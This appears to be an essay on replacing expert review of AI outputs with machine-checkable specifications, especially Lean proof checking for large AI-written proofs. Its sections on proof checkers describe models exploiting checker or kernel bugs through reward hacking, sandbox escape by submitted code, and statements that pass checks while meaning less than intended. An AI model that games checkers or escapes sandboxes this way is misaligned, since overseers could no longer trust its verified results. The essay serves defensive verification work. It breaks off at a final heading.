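# Replacing expert review of AI outputs with machine-checkable specifications

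## From reading outputs to writing checks

A machine-checkable specification states, in a language a computer can evaluate, the requirements an output must meet. The output may be a program, a mathematical proof, a change to existing code, or anything else with properties precise enough to write down. A checker is a program that decides whether an output meets the specification. An expert who wants to know whether an AI system's work is right can either read and judge each output or write a specification once and run the checker on every output.

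Experts usually check AI outputs by reading them, and the time this takes grows with both the number of outputs and their length. The strain is easiest to see in software, where firms keep records of who reviewed what. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers through the change. By April 2026 the volume of pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reads before they go in) had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier size. The median change had also lengthened, from 35 lines to 61. If reading time is roughly proportional to length, the firm needed about five times as much reading from 1.5 times as many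 reviewers. Instead, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to about 21%.

The effect on code quality is less clear. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes, though He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. Reviewers mostly report strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company, where the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, while 22% disagreed. Developers who used AI to help them review had no less trouble keeping up, possibly because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to use such tools. And 71% said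 their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. More of the reviewer's job is now working out what a change was meant to do, which is what a specification records.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, generalize the problem to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of producing work falls with computing power while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human hours, so verification becomes the limit on growth. The argument is theoretical, and specifications put in doubt the premise that verification stays tied to human hours, since an hour spent writing a check can serve many outputs. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann prefers AI-written code that comes with a proof of correctness to AI-written code that people have reviewed. Such proofs used to be far too expensive. The seL4 operating-system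 kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took 20 person-years. Models are now taking over that work. Kleppmann grants that the difficulty then moves to defining the specification correctly. Whether it is worth replacing review with proof depends on how much expert time that takes.

### From tests to proofs

Specifications differ in how many inputs they cover, and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) places them along a range. Input-output tests take the least effort. Each test fixes the right answer for one input, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Next come runtime contracts, which are conditions the computer checks each time the program runs. They apply to whatever inputs turn up in use, but they slow the program down and catch a fault only after it has occurred. Proofs take the most effort. A proof establishes before the program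 runs that the condition holds for all possible inputs, but the expert has to write the condition in a language that supports proof, and a person or a tool has to find the proof.

Lahiri's example of a function that removes duplicates from a list shows why it is worth writing down what code should do instead of only reading the output. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that appears more than once. Both are fair readings of the request. In the example, the user wants the second, but the model writes code that does the first and looks fine.

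A single test settles which reading the user meant:

```
assert dedupe([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]
```

A function that returned [1, 3, 4] whatever its input would pass this test. A postcondition, which is a condition relating the output to the input, applies to every list. Here is Lahiri's postcondition for the second reading, with the variables renamed:

```
all(given.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
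all(x in result for x in given if given.count(x) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. The second requires every number that occurs exactly once in the original list to appear in the result. A computer can check both lines while the program runs, or a proof can establish the same requirements for all lists.

### Too weak and too strong

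For the list above, this postcondition wrongly accepts [1, 1, 3, 4] because it doesn't forbid repeated numbers. It also accepts [4, 3, 1], which is wrong if the user expected the original order. A specification is *too weak* if it accepts some outputs the expert would reject (false acceptances), and *too strong* if it rejects some outputs the expert would accept (false rejections).

Earlier postconditions for the same function were weaker still. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, where GPT-4 wrote a one-line postcondition for each reading. The one for the keep-one-copy reading compares only the number of distinct values before and after, so it accepts an unchanged list. The one for the other reading is just the first of Lahiri's two postconditions, and an empty list satisfies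 it. Endres and colleagues describe this second postcondition as matching the programmer's intent, and it does in one respect, since it never rejects a right answer. The weakest possible postcondition is simply "true". Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecRL* that any program satisfies it and that a proof tool will accept it.

One line closes all the holes:

```
result == [x for x in given if given.count(x) == 1]
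```

This specification is complete, meaning it is not too weak, but it is also a working program for the task. An expert who can judge this line could have judged the function just as easily, so the specification saves no work on a job this small. It starts to save work when the function is long and intricate, perhaps because it has to handle enormous lists quickly, while the line that defines a right answer stays the same. If the user does not care about order, the line is also too strong, because it rejects [4, 3, 1]. Only the user knows whether order matters, so somebody has to spend time comparing the specification with what the user meant.

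According to *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), a specification that is too weak can lead a proof tool to certify an incorrect program, while one that is too strong can make a correct program fail. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice, because a false acceptance, unlike a failure, doesn't prompt anyone to look.

Many research papers describe specifications as "sound" and "complete", but they disagree about which word has which meaning. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject right behaviour and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues use the words the other way round, as do *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

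| Fault | Lahiri | Agarwal, Wang, Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak: accepts wrong outputs | incomplete | unsound |
| Too strong: rejects right outputs | unsound | incomplete |

The terms are easy to confuse because specifications with the same fault, a missing guarantee, can get opposite labels. Lahiri discusses a specification for finding the elements two lists share and calls it sound but incomplete, since an empty list satisfies it. Wang and colleagues discuss a specification for picking the shortest list in a collection and call it complete but unsound. It fixes the length of the answer but does not require the answer to come from the collection, so if the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], it permits [9].

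Even papers that use Lahiri's sense may measure specifications against different things. Huang and colleagues compare the specification with what the existing program does, whether or not anyone wanted that behavior. In one case from *SWE-Proof* (2026), a specification counted as complete because it rejected the one known bug, but it would still have accepted a program that returned the wrong fallback text. "Too weak" and "too strong" avoid this confusion. Of the contested terms, only "complete specification" is worth keeping, in the sense given above.

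### What each strategy costs

Suppose there are N outputs and an expert needs h hours to read and judge one. Suppose also that a specification takes W hours to write and V hours to validate, where validating means finding out whether it accepts and rejects what the expert would. A specification seldom covers the whole judgment. Code can return the right answer and still be impossible to maintain. If c is the share of the judgment that the specification covers, the expert still spends (1 − c)h hours on each output. So:

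- reading costs N·h
- specifying costs W + V + N(1 − c)h
- the two are equal when N = (W + V) / (c·h)

Take h = 2, W = 20, V = 10 and c = 0.9. These are invented figures, but not silly ones.

| Outputs (N) | Reading, hours | Specifying, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 17 | 34 | 33.4 |
| 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 230 |

The break-even point is just under 17 outputs. At a hundred outputs, specifying takes a quarter of the time that expert review does. As the number grows further, most of the remaining time goes to experts reviewing the tenth of the judgment that the specification doesn't cover. The break-even point is quite sensitive to V, the time needed to validate the specification. If V were 60 hours instead of 10, break-even would move to 45 outputs.

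In practice, W and V vary enormously. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) gives a figure of over 40 hours of maintainer effort per task for FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of whether a project's maintainer would merge a piece of AI-written code. That figure covers building the whole task, and the specification is only part of that work. At the other extreme, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) describes building 100 test cases with the help of an AI agent in four to five days, including one or two days of human review. With eight-hour days, that is five to ten minutes of review per case. The choice of problem probably explains much of the gap. The agent looked for problems with a special structure and a known method of solution, whereas a maintainer's standards were not designed for a machine to check.

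The formula counts hours but ignores mistakes. A tired reader misjudges an occasional output, while a fault in a specification causes the same error in every output it affects. The more outputs depend on a specification, the more time it is worth spending to get it right, so V should increase with N. I expect V to grow much more slowly than N, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

### Two meanings of "flat"

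The attraction of specifications is that expert time might stay flat while AI output grows. That can mean two things.

The first is that expert time stays flat as outputs become more numerous. Reusing a specification achieves this almost automatically, because W and V are spent only once, running the checker takes no expert time, and very little is left for experts to review if c is close to 1. But N counts only outputs that answer the same request. A hundred attempts at one function share a specification, while the pull requests that He and colleagues studied mostly do not, since each change has its own purpose. A specification used for a single output saves expert time only if W + V is less than c·h, which is 1.8 hours with the figures above. Some requirements apply to every change, such as not breaking what already works. These are easy to reuse, but they cover a much smaller share of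 the judgment.

The second meaning is that expert time stays flat as outputs become harder. This is a much stronger claim, because it requires that W and V not grow with difficulty and that c not fall. The duplicates function meets this condition as long as only the program gets harder, since the one-line specification is the same for three lines of code as for three thousand. The condition fails when the request itself gets bigger. Specifying can still take less time than reading at every level of difficulty, even as expert time grows. Suppose each output becomes ten times as hard to read, and the specification ten times as hard to write and validate (h = 20, W = 200, V = 100). Break-even is still about 17 outputs, and at a hundred outputs specifying still takes a quarter of the time that reading does, but the expert now spends 500 hours instead of 50.

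Measurements of AI progress already face this problem. The research organisation METR grades a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Its tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a machine can evaluate, so METR can run the same checks on each new model. In May 2026, though, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure reliably beyond that length, someone has to devise longer tasks, define success on them, and in most cases pay skilled people to work through them.

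## What a proof checker decides and what it takes on trust

In formal mathematics, the specification is the statement of a theorem, the output is a proof, and a program decides whether the proof establishes the statement. The most popular such program among mathematicians is Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's community library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. How much expert time Lean saves depends on what it decides and what it leaves to the expert.

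### From statement to kernel

Lean checks a proof in three stages. First, the elaborator translates the statement and its definitions into Lean's core language, filling in details that ordinary notation omits, such as whether "2" means a whole number or a real number. Next, Lean builds a proof term, which is a complete record of the derivation in the same language. Authors usually produce this term by writing tactics, which are small programs that search for the steps and assemble them. Finally, the kernel, the small core of the system, checks the term by fixed rules, such as the rule that a proof of "A implies B" applied to a proof of A gives a proof of B. In Lean's logic, every statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement.

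The kernel checks a term the same way regardless of where it came from. If a buggy tactic or a language model's guess produces a wrong term, the kernel should still reject it at the last stage. Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that this design makes Lean a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

Here is a complete example, with comments marking what a person has to read:

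```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k     -- read this
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) := -- and this
  ⟨n, rfl⟩                                        -- skip this
```

The definition makes a number n even if n = k + k for some k. The theorem states that n + n is even for every n. The proof takes k to be n, which leaves n + n = n + n. This holds by `rfl`, Lean's name for the fact that anything equals itself. Even if the proof were a million lines long, the expert would only have to read two lines, the definition and the theorem statement. Those lines need care, because if the definition mistakenly said n = k, every number would count as even and the kernel would still accept a proof of the theorem.

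The expert also depends on everything the definitions refer to, here `Nat` (the whole numbers from zero up) and `+`. Other people have already read the definitions in Mathlib.

The length of a proof term is a poor guide to how much work the kernel has to do. *Introduction to Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, gives the example of 2 + 2 = 4, where the tactic `decide` produces a term of just a few symbols and the kernel does the arithmetic while checking it. Whether the term is long or short, the computer does the work instead of an expert.

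### Lean's four checks

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, describes four checks, each stricter than the last. The simplest is a pair of blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. This is enough for everyday work among people who trust one another. But the marks can mislead when a theorem relies on another whose proof is unfinished. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and it treats the gap as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof.

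The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by listing every axiom behind a theorem, including those that it inherits from other theorems. Lean's own logic has three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: objects that a chosen relation treats as equivalent become equal when grouped together.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from anything that is not empty.

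Any other entry in the listing needs an explanation. The listing would have caught a problem in 2025 with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. Some proofs in its paper were false but had passed because a bug left gaps without a warning, according to a participant in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum.

The listing also shows whether a proof used native evaluation. For a heavy calculation, Lean can run compiled code instead of the kernel's slower evaluation, and it records the result as an extra axiom. Anyone who accepts the proof therefore also trusts the compiler. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits reported, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, that native evaluation could yield a false theorem that still showed blue check marks. The kernel was not at fault,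 and `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom. The firm found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and the rest five days after it.

The next stronger check is `lean4checker`, which reruns the kernel on the proofs Lean stored while building a project. This catches theorems that the project's own code added without a kernel check. But the result can be trusted only if the stored files are well formed and building the project did not compromise the computer.

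The strictest check uses the comparator, which works from two separate files. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the definitions and the theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Another party, perhaps a model, submits a solution file with the same theorems and their proofs. The comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which is a restricted environment that limits what the code can do to the machine. It then exports the result to a plain format and examines it outside the sandbox. As the documentation for Lean's *Comparator* sets out, it confirms three things:

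- The solution proves the same statements as the challenge, with the same definitions behind them.
- The proofs use only the axioms on a permitted list.
- The kernel accepts the proofs.

Henrik Böving, who developed the comparator, described its design in the forum discussion *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). The comparator's core logic took 176 lines of code, and checking one new proof took 20 seconds on a single processor core. An expert would take far longer, but Böving thought this was still too slow for training models, which may require an answer within a second.

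### Why unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious

Lean's official guidance distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or compromise the system. Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommend using the comparator for any proof that might be malicious.

A Lean file is a program, and building it can run arbitrary code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, describes compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem inside a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files.

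If developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, they reward false proofs that pass because of errors in the checker as well as correct ones. Jason Rute warned that without a fast and reliable checker, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean. A person's mistakes rarely happen to match a flaw in the checker, but a model that makes thousands of attempts and learns from the successful ones is much more likely to find such a flaw, whether or not it has intentions.

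Expert review could move a proof out of the malicious class, but the checker is supposed to make that review unnecessary. With the comparator, the expert needs to read only the challenge file. Böving cautioned against generating that file automatically from the model's own solution, because the method assumes that the challenge is trustworthy.

A challenge can also leave something for the solver to define, and then a person may have to read part of the answer. Suppose a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true or false and leaves a blank for the answer. A solver could fill the blank with the conjecture itself and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. The proof would be correct but wouldn't show whether the conjecture is true. The comparator's documentation therefore requires an extra check of every such solution, by a person if necessary.

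### What remains on trust

Even after the strictest check, five assumptions remain.

| What remains trusted | What would go wrong if it failed |
|---|---|
| The logic | Lean's rules would permit a contradiction, and so a proof of anything |
| The kernel code | A programming mistake would let a wrong proof through |
| The plumbing | The comparator would export or compare the files incorrectly |
| The sandbox | Submitted code would escape and tamper with the check |
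| The human-written statement | The proof would be correct but establish something nobody meant |

The user also has to follow the instructions, for example by not compiling the solution on the same machine beforehand.

The logic is probably the safest of the five. Hales cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 work translating ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory, with added axioms asserting that very large infinite sets exist. Someone who trusts set theory with those axioms therefore has little reason to doubt Lean's rules.

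The first four assumptions are the same for every theorem, so Lean's developers can work on them once for all users, and the expert doesn't have to spend more time on them as the number of proofs grows. But a failure in any of them could affect every proof that depends on it, and the kernel had several failures in 2026.

### Kernel bugs and independent kernels

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept any theorem, but it did not affect the comparator, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026).

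Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was wrong and relied on a different bug in the kernel. The developers acknowledged in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) that this bug did affect the comparator. The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda did not share Lean's bug, and that the proof exploited an unrelated bug in a week-old copy of nanoda that the current version had already fixed. Lean's developers had a fix for their kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

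In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson criticizes Lean for storing large proof terms and for putting so much into its kernel. The usual defence of proof terms is that a second program can check them, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Some evidence on the other side came two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search for more mistakes in the Lean kernel. De Moura reported that the search found several and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that two kernels can fail in different places, but not how often a second kernel would stop a false proof submitted in earnest, because people had gone looking for these bugs. It would still be a mistake to multiply two small failure rates as if they were independent.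 A capable model can search for a proof that gets past both kernels, and Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen the earlier report of nanoda's bug.

Lean has since added more kernels. According to an earlier version of *Validating a Lean Proof*, the comparator used only the official one. With the setting that the developers now recommend for malicious proofs, it uses several, so a programming mistake matters only if it affects all of them or if each has a flaw that the same proof can exploit. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes four that come with Lean in addition to the official kernel:

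- nanoda, written independently in the language Rust.
- lean4lean, written in Lean. It follows the official kernel closely, and it had the same bug in July.
- con-leche, also written in Lean. Claude wrote it under heavy human supervision, together with a proof that it is consistent.
- con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. It guards against faults in Lean's own compiler.

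The consistency proof for con-leche still requires trust in the consistency of the underlying set theory and in the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of about three dozen checkers, tests each one on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026 the official kernel got all of them right. It took about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, while the fastest entry took about one. A fixed set of tests can't rule out bugs nobody has thought of, but it makes old ones much less likely to return. Size is a harder problem, and De Moura concedes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

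### The statement

Checking a proof with more kernels does not show that the statement means what its author intended. In December 2026, Karazoupis tested this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered statement replaced exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so 3 + 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. An online version of the comparator ran six kernel checks on the proof, and all six accepted it. The altered statement is true, so the checks were correct, but it is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture.

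A misstatement can also be too strong. Buzzard's Xena post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel should reject every attempt to prove it.

Buzzard thinks a mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a statement is right. Sometimes the code simply proves a different result from the paper's. Of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Anyone can find this out by reading the statement, but a successful check doesn't reveal it.

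In other cases the statement itself is long. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. Someone has to check those definitions before anyone can trust a proof of the conjecture, however short.

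## Large formal proofs as the best case for flat checking costs

An expert needs a lot of time to check a statement that relies on 10,000 lines of new definitions. Many famous theorems, by contrast, take only a few lines to state in old, familiar terms. If an expert only wants to know whether such a theorem is true, the specification covers the whole question, so expert time should stay flat both as proofs become more numerous and as they become harder. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released several formal proofs large enough to test this.

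### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof, which Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. Lean's problem page *Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the goal in one line, the last one below. The three definitions above it are from Mathlib.

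```
def FermatLastTheoremWith (R : Type*) [Semiring R] (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c : R, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
def FermatLastTheoremFor (n : ℕ) : Prop := FermatLastTheoremWith ℕ n
def FermatLastTheorem : Prop := ∀ n ≥ 3, FermatLastTheoremFor n

theorem fermat_last_theorem : FermatLastTheorem
```

The first definition takes a number system R and an exponent n, and requires that no three nonzero members of R satisfy the equation. The second sets R to the whole numbers, starting from zero. The third requires this for every exponent of 3 or more. The "≠ 0" conditions exclude the zero solution that makes Buzzard's two-line version false.

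A reader has to inspect three definitions, along with Mathlib's whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof has about 13 million lines, or 2.6 million for each line of the statement. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. People wrote only one line of the Lean code, which states the goal for positive whole numbers. The finished project derives Mathlib's version from that line, and the comparator confirmed that the statement was the intended one.

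Nobody has to read the intermediate theorems to trust the final one. If an agent misstated an intermediate theorem and the misstatement was false, the kernel would accept no proof of it, and the agents would waste some computing time. If the misstatement was true, it would either be useless for the next step or be good enough anyway. Neither mistake could change the meaning of the final theorem, which mentions only whole numbers. False statements did turn up during the run. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma based on an argument, and another found a counterexample by computing a case.

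Several of the intermediate theorems bear the names of well-known results, such as Ribet's theorem, but cover only the special cases that this proof needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. An expert who wants to reuse one has to read its statement and the definitions behind it, so the effort of checking stays flat only for the final theorem.

The checking takes mostly machine time. Claude's agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and compiles each proof separately, taking the statements it depends on as given. Because a "Proved" mark on the platform was therefore not enough, the team recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform, then built them as one project that would fail if the final theorem used any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

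Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, independently audited the code. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he ran the standard checking tool and had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. Buzzard read the roughly 100 flagged lines and found that they defined a convenience tactic.

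The original proof took experts much longer to check. Wiles presented it in June 1993, and about two months into the review, a question from one reviewer exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, in the end with Richard Taylor's help. Anthropic recounts that a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year. One formal statement of the theorem would have been enough to check all 621, although their authors would first have had to write them in Lean.

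### Navier–Stokes and the choice of statement

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the few research problems that need only three definitions. OpenAI proved that the equations can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents found the proof after 88 hours. The group that found it had about 10,000 agents working at once and used roughly 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write a Lean version and verify it.

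The official problem offers four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them settles it:

| | Fluid fills all of space | Flow repeats periodically in space |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth flow always continues, with no outside force | A | B |
| Flow can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed | C | D |

OpenAI proved C and D. C differs from A in more than its conclusion, because A is about a fluid with no outside force, while whoever proves C can choose a force. Proving C therefore leaves A open. A checker can accept a proof of C, but it cannot detect that a reader has mistaken that proof for a refutation of A. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released another major result, a proof that the equations can break down with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Both proofs have computer-checkable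 versions, according to the mathematician Terence Tao.

The word "smooth" matters just as much. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built singular solutions by adding infinitely many layers of flow. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their work did not meet the prize criteria. A Lean statement that did not require a smooth force could have described a problem much closer to the one they had already solved.

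For alternative C, the official description by Charles Fefferman numbers seven conditions. They are:

1. the equation of motion
2. incompressibility
3. the starting flow
4. how fast the starting flow dies away at a distance
5. how fast the force dies away
6. the smoothness of the solution
7. a limit on the solution's energy

A person checking a Lean version has to find all seven in the code and look up how it defines derivatives and smoothness. This is more work than for Fermat, but it still means reading only about a page, while the written proof has 166 pages.

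Loosening the condition on the force makes the theorem easier to prove, because there are more forces to choose from, but loosening the condition on the solution makes it harder, because there are more solutions to rule out. A reader has to know whether a mistake in each condition would make the theorem easier or harder to prove.

In a January 2026 discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Tomas Skrivan examined an earlier formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, remembered as mostly AI-generated, and judged it incorrect. Among other details, Skrivan noted that the code made a solution's end time a real number, whereas the official problem asks about all future time. A statement that asked only for a smooth solution up to some finite time would be far too weak, since mathematicians have long known that smooth flows stay smooth for a short while.

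Public confidence in OpenAI's own statement of the problem seems to have rested partly on the assumption that someone had checked it. One commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), after talking to better-informed people, thought a misstated problem was more likely than a bug in Lean, and presumed that experts had carefully checked the statement by then. A minor lemma might attract none of the expert readers that a famous problem does.

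### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, without comments or an accompanying paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a written version had passed 250,000 pages. At an hour a page, one expert would need about 125 years of full-time work to read it.

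The statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published an account of it more than a year before the proof. Lightly reformatted, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so the condition s ≠ 1 keeps an arbitrary value from affecting the hypothesis.

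The definition is short, but `riemannZeta` depends on other definitions, so the statement takes more inspection than Fermat's equation. Mathematicians read those definitions and agreed that they give the classical hypothesis. Volunteers also combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is useful evidence that the formal statement has its usual consequences.

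Eight days before the release, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026) summarizes them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Only the first question needs a mathematician's judgment, and for the Riemann hypothesis most of the work of answering it was finished before the proof existed.

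Machines could do nearly all the rest. Within two days, Andrew Sutherland of MIT and a group of volunteers had compiled the whole archive and confirmed that its copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. Lean's own checker and four other kernels accepted the proof, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, though some of the slowest runs were still going the next morning.

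### Forty hours a page

Until recently, formal proof was a poor way to save expert time, because experts had to write the formal proofs. The mathematician John D. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about forty hours. Reading such a page takes an hour or two at most, so formalizing proofs would have taken far more expert time than reading them, no matter how many there were.

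Cook uses the estimate to calculate how much human effort the Navier–Stokes proof would have taken. If a textbook page takes 40 person-hours and a page of a research paper takes 20 times as much effort, then 166 pages take 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI's system took 17 hours, so Cook puts the reduction at four orders of magnitude.

The arithmetic is right, but the factor of 20 is an assumption, and the total is proportional to it. With a factor of 5, the total would be 33,200 hours. With no extra factor, it would be 6,640, which is still more than three years of full-time work for one person. The number of pages is also not a very good guide. Textbook pages mostly depend on earlier pages of the same book, while a research paper can cite anything, and someone has to formalize whatever the library lacks. Wiles's paper has 129 pages, but Buzzard says that the Fermat run formalized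 thousands of pages of literature. At forty hours a page, even 2,000 pages would take 80,000 hours with no extra factor. Cook's total is therefore believable as a rough estimate.

The comparison with 17 hours is weaker because Cook's 132,800 hours are labour, while the 17 hours are elapsed time, with an unstated number of agents working in parallel. If 1,000 agents ran for the whole time, they worked 17,000 agent-hours, and the ratio falls from nearly 8,000 to about 8.

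Money is a fairer basis for comparing costs. A commenter on Cook's post put the computing bill for the formalization at $1 million to $2 million, or roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. The commenter gave no source, but the figure is compatible with what OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta, that the whole effort cost several million dollars. On those numbers, formalization became about 13 times cheaper, which is a big drop but far less than four orders of magnitude. The Fermat run looks cheaper still, at $300,000 by The Next Web's estimate, which multiplied the run's six billion tokens by the list price of a comparable model. Buzzard's project has £1 million over five years, although it is building a more general and readable library.

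Expert time may well have fallen by as much as Cook suggests. During the Fermat run, people occasionally gave instructions about priorities, such as to push on with Mazur's theorem, but wrote none of the proof. The computation needed still grows with the size of the proof, and formal proofs are much longer than human ones. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. Another commenter on Computational Complexity reports factors of around 1,000 for some recent computer science formalizations that relied on language models. A factor that large meant years of extra work when people wrote formal proofs, but now it mostly means more tokens and longer builds.

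### Knowing that a theorem is true

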